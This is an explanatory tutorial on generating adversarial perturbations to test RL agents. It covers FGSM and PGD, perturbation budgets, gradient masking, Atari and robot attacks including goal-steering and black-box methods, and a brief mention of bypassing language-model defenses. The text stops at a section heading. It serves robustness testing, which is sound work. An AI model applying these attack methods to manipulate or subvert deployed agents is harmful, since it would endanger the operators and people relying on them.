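# Generating adversarial data perturbations to test AI agents

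## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what changes when the target is an agent

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the data a machine-learning system receives, chosen by search or optimization to make the system fail. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found around 2013 that they could make a neural network name the wrong object by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Testers now apply the same idea to agents, which are learned systems that repeatedly receive data and choose actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model that operates software.

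Some testers have a real attacker in mind. Others want to know how badly a system can fail at all, which random trials reveal poorly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. An adversary, meaning the procedure that chooses the perturbations, searches for that failure.

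### Agents, policies and return

An agent works in a loop. At each step, it receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. An episode is one run of the task, from start to finish or failure, and the return is the total reward from an episode. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and it may output one action or a probability for each possible action.

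The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, define it by six things: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function R, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no memory of how the environment got there. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

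J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor γᵗ makes later rewards count for less. Set γ to 1 and the sum is the plain total.

An agent's observation can differ from the true state of its environment. A camera shows only one side of an object, for example, and a GPS reading can be off by a few metres. An adversary that perturbs observations exploits this difference. The agent acts on the altered observation, while the environment continues from the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

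### Finding a perturbation for one input

A network with parameters θ takes an input x, such as an image, and a loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how far its output is from the correct answer y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. Both use a gradient to choose the adjustments. For an attack, the gradient has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

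Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The method moves every input value by the same amount ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. It needs one gradient computation. Because no value moves by more than ε, the perturbation stays within an l-infinity limit of ε.

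For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x, this crude step is the best possible one. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, the largest change comes from setting η = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. For example, ten thousand pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.01 give a shift of 1. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1.

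Neural networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation accounts for their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what it predicts. FGSM often succeeds anyway, but the gradient it measures at the start of a long step may be wrong by the end.

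The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and measure again after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Under an l-infinity limit, Π clips each value to within ε of its original. Images need a second clip because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, an 8-bit pixel must stay between 0 and 255. FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε.

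PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so testers restart it from random points inside the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from two small image datasets, and they acknowledged that rare higher peaks might exist. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, reports that iterative perturbations often outperform single-step ones against agents.

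When the target is an agent, nobody supplies a correct answer y at each step. An attacker can instead raise the loss on the action the agent would have chosen without the perturbation, or pick a bad action and lower the loss on it.

### A worked example, and why a budget needs a norm and units

Suppose an agent's policy uses three sensor values, s, to choose between two actions, left and right. It computes a margin w·s with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and goes right if the margin is positive. In the current state, s = (0.1, 0.05, 0.1), the margin is 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2, so the agent goes right.

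FGSM moves each value against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.06, the agent receives (0.04, 0.11, 0.04), the margin is 0.08 − 0.11 + 0.02 = −0.01, and the agent goes left. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches the same point in three steps, with margins of 0.13, 0.06 and −0.01. Clipping then blocks a fourth step. The two methods agree on a linear policy because the slope never changes.

How small a perturbation is enough? That depends on how one measures it.

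| Measure of size | Size at which the margin reaches zero | The change itself |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity: the largest change to any value | 0.2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.057 | (−0.057, +0.057, −0.057) |
| l2: the straight-line distance moved | 0.2 / 2.291 ≈ 0.087 | (−0.076, +0.038, −0.019) |
| Change to the first value only | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) |

A slightly larger perturbation flips the action. So a budget of 0.08 is enough to flip this policy's action under the l-infinity measure, but not under the other two.

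The choice of units can affect the threshold just as much. If the first value is a distance in metres and an engineer converts it to centimetres, the state becomes (10, 0.05, 0.1), the weights become (0.02, −1, 0.5), and the policy behaves exactly as before. Yet the l-infinity threshold is now 0.2 / 1.52 ≈ 0.13, more than double. Images have the same problem in a milder form, because a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. A robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and unit.

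Even a properly stated ε needs a justification. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on sensor precision, reasoning that a change too small for the sensor to record should not alter the model's answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly and defend them mainly as a well-defined starting point.

### What time adds

A classifier test ends once the classifier gives its label, but an agent's action changes the state it faces next, so one perturbed step can lead to later errors. Suppose that going left lowers the first value of the true state by 0.15. After the single perturbed step above, the true state is (−0.05, 0.05, 0.1), with a margin of −0.1 − 0.05 + 0.05 = −0.1. Because the margin is now negative, the agent repeats the error and goes left again, even though its observation is accurate.

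Feedback can also help the agent. A steering policy that drifts on one bad frame may correct itself on the next good one. Whether feedback will help or hurt is hard to predict from the policy alone. Finding out requires a closed-loop test, in which the perturbed actions change the observations that follow. A test on recorded observations isn't enough, because the recording continues as if the agent had acted correctly.

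The adversary can also choose when to attack. In a state where the margin is 0.02 instead of 0.2, a tenth of the perturbation is enough to flip the action, but the state where an action is easiest to flip may not be one where flipping it does much damage. For a related attack on card-playing agents, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) approximates the damage from forcing a bad action at a decision point as the probability of reaching that point times the difference in value between the best action and the forced one. For a driving agent, that difference is close to zero on an empty straight road but may be as large as the value of the whole episode at a junction. A perturbation budget for an agent therefore has to state how many steps the adversary may alter as well as how far it may move each value.

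Attacks on agents need a different measure of success because a changed action, unlike a wrong label, is not in itself a failure. The usual measure is lost return, the agent's return without the adversary minus its return with it. Where the task has a definite failure, such as a crash, testers may instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the adversary reaches its stated goal. Using FGSM at each step to push the agent off its preferred action does not optimize either measure, because it ignores what happens after that step. The adversary that changes the most actions may therefore not be the one that reduces the return most.

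### Changing the observation or changing the environment

Attacks on an agent can target more than its observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also lists the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself. For example, an outside force can push a robot, or a tester can change the robot's mass so that the same action has a different result. Kujur's adversary removes legal actions from those the agent can choose.

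An attack can also reach an agent through an opponent's actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in over 97% of games, although amateur humans beat those opponents easily. KataGo received accurate information about the board throughout, but its opponents steered the game into positions that it handled badly.

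Whether a perturbation changes the observation or the state itself affects how to interpret a result. When only the observation changes, the best action in the true state at that moment stays the same, and a second, unperturbed sensor could in principle let the agent find it. A gust of wind changes the state itself. The best action may then change too, or no good action may remain, so a drop in return may show only that the task got harder. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a printed patch on a table is a real object in the environment, but it affects the agent only through the camera image, so it makes sense to treat it as a perturbed observation.

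### Access, budget and search effort

FGSM and PGD need white-box access, meaning access to the agent's parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the adversary can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may include scores or only the final choice. It can then estimate gradients from many queries, or craft a perturbation on a substitute model, since such perturbations often work on the target too. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on standard image benchmarks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may take over 100,000 queries.

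A developer testing their own agent already has its parameters and has little reason to test without them. An agent that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse does not follow.

The budget limits how much the adversary may change, where, on how many steps, and in how many attempts against the running system. Search effort is the computation, practice queries or training the adversary uses in private to find a good change within that budget. Confusing the two makes the agent look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a system that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The budget can fairly include a cap on attempts, which an operator could enforce, but usually not a cap on the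 adversary's own computing time.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations as a simple check on whether an attack ran long enough. If the attack improves, the original search had not finished.

The check takes more computation for agents, since scoring one candidate adversary may require running whole episodes. Some adversaries are themselves trained networks, and Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest adversary against one agent often do poorly against another. They trained 2,328 adversaries per agent, where earlier evaluations typically used 30 to 200. This result comes from one preprint on simulated control tasks, but limited search can only err toward overstating an agent's robustness, because the worst return a tester finds can never be lower than the true worst case. Further search can only bring it closer.

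### Matched controls

If an agent's return halves under attack, the adversary may have found a specific weakness, or the agent may be unable to cope with any kind of noise. To tell which, the tester runs a matched control, applying a random or unoptimized change with the same budget and comparing the returns.

In the worked example, drawing each of the three changes at random between −0.06 and 0.06 flips the action about once in 10,000 draws, while FGSM flips it every time. If each value instead moves by the full 0.06 in a random direction, one of the eight possible patterns flips the action. Both methods could be called "random noise of size 0.06", so the control has to be described as exactly as the attack. The gap between random noise and FGSM widens in high dimensions because the random changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that zero-mean noise has an expected effect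 of zero on a weighted sum.

Kujur's card-game experiments include a well-made control. When the learned adversary restricted the agent's choices at about 65 decision points, the agent lost an average of 2.32 per hand. It lost 1.03 per hand when the same number of points were chosen at random, and about 0.10 with no interference. The choice of points clearly mattered, but the amount of interference accounts for about two-fifths of the damage. Without the control, a reader would have attributed that share to the adversary's skill. A control for perturbed observations should likewise match the number of attacked steps.

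### Weak attacks that pass for robustness

If the worked policy rounded each sensor value to the nearest 0.01 before computing the margin, a tiny change to the input would have no effect on the output, and every slope would be zero. FGSM would therefore compute a perturbation of zero, and PGD would not move either. A tester would record an attack success rate of 0%, but the policy would still be vulnerable, since the observation (0.04, 0.11, 0.04) would still give a margin of −0.01 and send the agent left.

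Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits set in each defense's paper.

The defenses often failed for simple reasons. One switched off neurons at random, and its developers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws cut its accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031. Another resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, and they had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack and reduced accuracy to zero. For defenses with a step like rounding,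 they kept the step when computing the output and replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The same substitution defeats the rounded policy described above. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a network on PGD perturbations, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its original claim held.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or trains the attack against the specific system and defense under test, with full knowledge of both. Athalye and colleagues listed several symptoms of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, and even an unlimited budget falls short of 100% success. The list is useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test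 Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating the absence of these symptoms as proof that gradients are not masked.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may prove only that the attack was poor. Researchers have had to show this repeatedly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested thirteen later defenses with attacks built for each. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in another defense and added that attack code can also have bugs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defenses for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

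### Four questions for every case

Methods for perturbing agents differ so much in their machinery that it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What does the adversary change? It may be pixels, sensor readings, an object in view or a passage of text.
2. What limits the change? The answer should include the norm and units, or whatever replaces them, and the number of steps or attempts.
3. How does the adversary find the change? This covers its access to the agent, its search method and the effort it spends.
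4. How does the method handle time? An adversary may treat each step separately, pick its moments, or plan for the whole episode, and the test may or may not be closed-loop.

For the three-sensor policy, the adversary changes all three readings on one step, each by at most 0.06 in the sensor's own units. It computes the change from a single white-box gradient. The method does not account for time, so it did not search for the second wrong turn, which came from the environment.

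## Atari games: image noise and the choice of when to apply it

Researchers first tested adversarial perturbations against deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari 2600 games. The agent receives the screen image and picks a joystick action, and its return comes from the game score. Three groups published attacks between February and May 2017. Their agents were small by current standards and their figures are dated, but later work builds on their methods. All the attacks below change pixel values. They differ in how they limit the change, how they find it and how far ahead the attacker plans.

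### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three algorithms to train agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) instead train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For all three algorithms, the input was the last four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers.

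To apply FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, without a correct label, Huang and colleagues treated the trained agent's preferred action a* as the right one and used

J = −log π(a* | x)

Raising this loss lowers the probability of a*. This does not work directly with DQN, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes which Q-value is highest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The team therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. They used the softmax only to compute the gradient and did not change the agent.

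The experiments compared three limits on the size of the perturbation. The l-infinity limit lets every input value change by ε. The l2 limit allows the same straight-line distance as that change, which is ε√d for d inputs. The l1 limit allows the same sum of absolute changes, εd, but concentrates them on the inputs where the loss changes fastest. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, that sum is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In Pong, one l1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

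An l-infinity perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the average return by half or more in many combinations of game and algorithm. At the same ε, the l1 version did the most damage, and DQN agents were the most vulnerable. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes the agents look very fragile. But an 8-bit image file or video feed would round such a change away, so an adversary can deliver it only by editing the numbers inside the agent's software.

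The team then tested attacks without access to the target's parameters. They computed perturbations on a substitute agent trained with the same algorithm from different random starting weights, and then on one trained with a different algorithm. The damage shrank at each step, but in most games even perturbations from a different algorithm lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε. The l1 perturbations lost very little of their effect when transferred, perhaps because any agent that has learned to track a ball would mistake a false ball for a real one. The adversary could still train substitutes on the game itself, taking one and a half to two days per agent, so "black-box" is a weaker restriction here than the term might suggest.

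*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42-by-42 images. Random noise drawn between 0 and 0.02 had little effect and noise up to 0.05 did severe damage, whereas FGSM succeeded at 0.001. The comparison is not quite matched, because the random noise could only brighten the image and FGSM moves pixels both ways. But the gap is so wide that this mismatch hardly weakens the conclusion that optimization caused the failure.

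### Attacked frames as a second budget

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame the agent acted on. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that this wastes effort and invites detection, since an error in Pong costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. They wrote the adversary's problem as

minimize R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_L δ_L), with each bₜ equal to 0 or 1 and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

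Here R is the agent's expected return over an episode of L steps, δₜ is the perturbation prepared for step t, and bₜ says whether the adversary uses it. Γ caps the number of attacked steps. An exact solution is out of reach, because there are 2^L ways to choose the steps and each attack changes the frames that follow. Lin and colleagues replaced the search over steps with a rule based on the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

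c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

The adversary attacks when c(s) reaches a threshold β. Suppose the ball is about to reach the paddle and the agent assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to moving up, staying put and moving down. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.96. When the ball is on the far side of the screen, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, a gap of 0.03. An adversary with β = 0.5 attacks in the first state but not in the second.

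After picking a step, the adversary searches for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues found this perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's iterative optimization method, limiting its l-infinity norm to 0.007. They tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, and varied β to see how few steps they needed to attack. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

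The gap measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which is only a proxy for how much a mistake would lower its score. Kos and Song point out that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, so an agent might give 0.48 to each of two actions that both move the paddle up and 0.01 to each of the other four. The total probability of moving up is then 0.96, but the gap is only 0.47, so the adversary with β = 0.5 would not attack. For DQN agents, the gap also depends on the units of the score. Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 give a softmax gap of 0.07. If the game counted every point as ten, the values would be 10, 9 and 8 and the gap would be 0.58, with no change in how the agent plays. A threshold tuned on one game therefore can't simply be reused on another.

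Kos and Song instead timed their attack with the value function V(s), the agent's own estimate of the return still to come. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.001 only when V(s) exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a high value in Pong means the agent is about to score. This attacked about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Attacking every tenth frame regardless of the situation used about 125 frames and achieved little. Because the two schedules attack almost the same number of frames, the comparison is a good test of timing, although it covers only one game and one type of agent. If its episodes were about as long, the value-guided attack also affected roughly a tenth of the frames.

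Comparing that tenth with Lin and colleagues' 25% does not show which rule is better, because the perturbation methods, limits, image sizes and games all differed. Lin and colleagues also used a stricter test, since they were looking for the smallest share that matched a full attack.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, a 2022 paper that also covers attacks, strikes when the predicted value V(s) is low rather than high, for example when a running robot is already close to falling. Both rules can make sense for their own tasks, but V(s) measures how well the agent is doing, not how much a bad action would change that. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to measuring that change. Its adversary, which targets teams of agents, uses a Transformer to predict how much an attack starting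 at each step would reduce the value, and favours the steps with the largest predicted loss.

A limit on the number of perturbed steps assumes that the attacker can switch the perturbation on and off at will, whichever rule picks the steps. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) say this threat model is often unrealistic because the chosen steps are scattered across the episode. An intruder with a few seconds of access to a camera feed might find it easier to alter fifty consecutive frames than ten well-chosen ones.

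### Steering the agent toward a goal

Lowering the score is the simplest aim an adversary can have. Lin and colleagues also tried to lure an agent into a particular state, an attack they called "enchanting". It needs a plan, because the agent may have to take dozens of actions to get there. The method works as follows:

1. Before the attack, the adversary trains a video-prediction model that takes the current frames and a sequence of actions and predicts the resulting screen.
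2. It samples 2,000 action sequences of length H, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens lie closest to the target, draws new sequences resembling those, and repeats.
3. It takes the first action of the best sequence and searches for a perturbation that makes the agent choose that action.
4. The agent acts, the game moves on, and the adversary plans again from the new state.

Replanning at each step lets the adversary recover when a perturbation fails. In three of the five games, the agent ended close enough to the target more than 70% of the time for horizons under 40 steps. Seaquest and Chopper Command were harder because their enemies appear at random and the video model predicted them poorly. In those two games, the adversary was limited by how well it could predict the game rather than by how well it could control the agent.

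The 70% figure somewhat overstates the method's effectiveness. Lin and colleagues produced each target by playing random actions from the starting state, which guarantees that the target is reachable but does not make it harmful. Little on the screen changes over a handful of steps, so an agent that is not attacked might often end up about as close to the target. The success rates are hard to interpret without a comparison to such an agent.

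Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the adversary its own reward instead of a target state. They attacked eight DQN agents that played Pong well. The adversary earned a point whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent returned it.

To pursue this reward, Tretschk and colleagues put a second network g in front of the agent. It takes the screen x and outputs a perturbation, so the agent receives x + g(x). They treated the two networks as one large DQN and trained it as usual on the adversary's reward, but updated only the weights of g. Since Q-learning counts future reward, g learns perturbations that increase the adversary's later reward as well as its immediate reward. Training needs gradients through the agent and tens of millions of game frames, but afterwards the adversary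 needs only one pass through g per step. Using the negative of the agent's return as the adversary's reward would train g simply to make the agent lose.

Without an attack, the eight agents hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it far more often, about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. In a simpler baseline attack, a separate DQN chose an action at each step and FGSM pushed the agent toward it. This worked about as well as the learned network, g, against the five agents that the team had trained. The learned network did better only against the other three, which came from OpenAI and had been trained for longer. Against these, FGSM produced the chosen action just 49% to 61% of the time.

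Tretschk and colleagues (2018) limit the l2 distance to ε times the number of inputs, whereas Huang and colleagues' l2 formula multiplies ε by the square root of that number. At the same ε, the 2018 budget is 168 times larger, so its reported ε of 0.0001 is a looser limit than Huang and colleagues' 0.001. It allows an l2 distance of about 2.8. Spread evenly, that changes each pixel by about four brightness levels out of 255. Tretschk and colleagues describe the result as visible but harmless to a human player.

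Recent methods also take into account more than the current time step. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested on six Atari games, generates each perturbation from the preceding sequence of states, actions and perturbations. *CIVA* (2026) restricts its perturbations to directions that affect the agent's value estimate. With an l-infinity limit of 24/255, it removed 85.71% of the reward of a Pong agent that plans with a learned model of the game, against 66.67% for the next-best attack. Changing the agent's action probabilities more does not always lower the reward more. In a simulated walking task in the same paper, PA-AD changed those probabilities the most but lowered the reward by only 17.38%, while *CIVA* lowered it by 26.07%.

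### Keeping up with the game

Computing a new perturbation for each frame takes time, and the game keeps running in the meantime. Kos and Song found that the attack was as effective when they recomputed the FGSM perturbation only every tenth frame, reusing it in between, as when they recomputed it for every frame. This raises the possibility that a single perturbation could work for a whole episode.

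*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) computes such universal perturbations in advance. The adversary watches one episode, saves the states and copies the agent's network, so it needs white-box access. It keeps the states in which the agent's preferences among actions vary more than average, a measure similar to Lin and colleagues' gap. It then starts with a perturbation r of zero and goes through these states. Wherever r does not yet change the agent's action, the adversary finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to r, and limits the result to ε. It stops once r changes the action in 95% of the saved states or it reaches a cap on iterations. During the attack, it adds r to each input.

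This also removes a practical obstacle besides speed. An Atari agent usually acts on its last four frames, three of which are already in its memory when the newest one arrives. An attack that calculates a new perturbation for all four must therefore rewrite stored frames. One version of the universal attack applies the same perturbation to every frame, so the adversary can add it as each frame arrives, without changing the agent's memory.

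Tekgul and Marchal attacked agents trained with DQN and two newer algorithms, PPO and A2C, on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The version with a separate pattern for each of the four frames cut the return by more than half in every case at ε = 0.004 and above. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, all the optimized attacks completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop. FGSM, recomputed for each state, was the strongest attack, so the universal version is faster but somewhat weaker. Against Pong agents trained with the defensive method of Zhang and colleagues, every attack succeeded once ε reached 0.02.

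Tekgul and Marchal's conclusion that FGSM is too slow for real time holds only if the adversary must finish within the agent's own response time. The agents needed 0.4 to 0.9 milliseconds to respond, while FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds and adding the stored perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds. But the agents acted only on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second game, which leaves 67 milliseconds between decisions, enough to run FGSM about thirty times. An earlier attack, which paused the game for five to seven seconds to compute its perturbation, is too slow by either standard.

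### Attacking with fewer queries

Universal perturbations still require a copy of the agent's network. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) assume a black-box agent that reveals only its chosen actions, although the adversary can also observe the game's rewards. The adversary uses its own networks to compensate for not having the agent's gradients.

The first is a shadow value function, Q_shadow(s′, a), which estimates the return that follows when the agent sees a perturbed image s′ and takes action a. The adversary fits it to episodes played under attack. Because it is the adversary's own network, it supplies the gradient that the agent withholds. The second is a generator that turns a clean image into a perturbation within an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Training it means lowering

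−log D(s′) + λ Q_shadow(s′, a)

where D(s′) is the probability, according to a third network called the discriminator, that the image is clean. The first term keeps the perturbed image looking natural and the second drives down the agent's expected return, with λ setting the balance. SEBA alternates between updating the shadow function and updating the generator, since training both at once tends to be unstable. A learned world model, which predicts the next image and reward, adds four imagined steps to each real one.

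The Atari results, against agents trained with an improved DQN called Rainbow, compare SEBA with four other attacks:

| Attack | Access to the agent | Freeway | Pong | Alien | Game steps in training | Agent queries in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 | 21 | 8,858 | – | – |
| Critic-based | white-box | 24 | 14 | 3,911 | – | – |
| MAD | white-box | 21 | 15 | 3,364 | – | – |
| PA-AD | white-box | 6 | −21 | 443 | 2 million | 2 million |
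| OPTIMAL | black-box | 32 | 18 | 7,400 | 2 million | 2 million |
| SEBA | black-box | 10 | 3 | 982 | 80,000 | 400,000 |

The critic-based attack and MAD compute each perturbation separately. The critic-based attack aims for a low estimated value, while MAD tries to change the action as much as possible. PA-AD and OPTIMAL train an adversary by reinforcement learning. SEBA did far more damage than OPTIMAL, the other black-box attack, using 1/25 as many game steps and 1/5 as many queries to the agent. Once trained, SEBA does not query the agent.

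The world model accounts for only part of that saving. When the SEBA team removed it in tests on simulated robots, the attack stayed about as strong, but the number of real steps rose from 160,000 to 800,000. The number of agent queries did not change, because each imagined step still requires querying the real agent. The world model therefore helps an adversary who wants to limit real steps, but not one whose queries the operator counts or limits.

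SEBA also beat two attacks with white-box access. That result is suspicious because Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of masked gradients. Another possible explanation is that both losing attacks consider one step at a time, while SEBA optimizes the return. Either way, the two are weak baselines. Tekgul and Marchal destroyed the return of their own Pong agents with FGSM at a third of SEBA's ε, though those agents were trained differently. PA-AD, which uses gradients and also accounts for later steps, beat SEBA in all three games, so a developer who has the agent's weights would learn more about its worst case from PA-AD.

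## Simulated robots: training a second agent to find the worst perturbation

Most of the Atari attacks apply a fixed rule at every step, which can miss the perturbations that most reduce the agent's reward over a whole episode. On simulated robots, researchers search for those perturbations by training a second agent to perturb the first one's observations. This approach suits robots because their observations are short. The walking robots below receive 11 to 111 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds, far fewer than the pixels of an Atari screen.

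### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to include an adversary. They add one element, B. For every true state s, B(s) is the set of observations that the adversary may show the agent. An adversary ν is a rule that picks one member of this set, ν(s). Each step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
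2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves from the true state s to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent earns R(s, a, s′).

For the robots, B(s) contains every observation within an l-infinity limit of ε. The limit applies afresh at each step, however large the earlier perturbations were. (Limits defined over a whole episode are the subject of the next section.)

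Now hold the agent's policy fixed. The agent then becomes part of the adversary's environment, because it turns whatever observation the adversary shows into an action with known probabilities. If the adversary shows ŝ in state s, the probability of reaching s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

This depends only on s and ŝ, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The best policy in this process is the worst adversary for the agent. By standard theory, a worst adversary exists and does not need to randomize. A tester can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

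The argument assumes that the agent's action depends only on its current observation. If the agent has memory, the state that the adversary tracks must also include the contents of that memory.

### One step of the calculation

Write V(s) for the agent's expected return from state s under the worst adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

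V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Suppose a robot can either stride or shuffle. A stride earns 2 but leaves the robot off balance, in a state whose current estimate of V is 0. A shuffle earns 1 and leads to a stable state with an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9, striding is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 and shuffling is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The set B(s) contains three observations, and the agent responds differently to each:

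| Observation shown | Chance of a stride | Chance of a shuffle | Expected reward on this step | Value including later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Leaning slightly back | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Leaning slightly forward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The worst adversary makes the robot appear to lean forward, so the new estimate of V(s) is 3.6. An adversary that considered only the next reward would make the robot appear to lean back, because that gives the lowest next reward, 1.0. But this would raise the agent's value from 9.2 to 10. To do the most harm here, the adversary has to allow a higher next reward.

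This calculation is called a backup. The full method sweeps through every state, performing one backup for each, and repeats the sweep until the values settle. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 44 sweeps to reduce the error to 1% of its starting size.

### A weakness that does not come from the neural network

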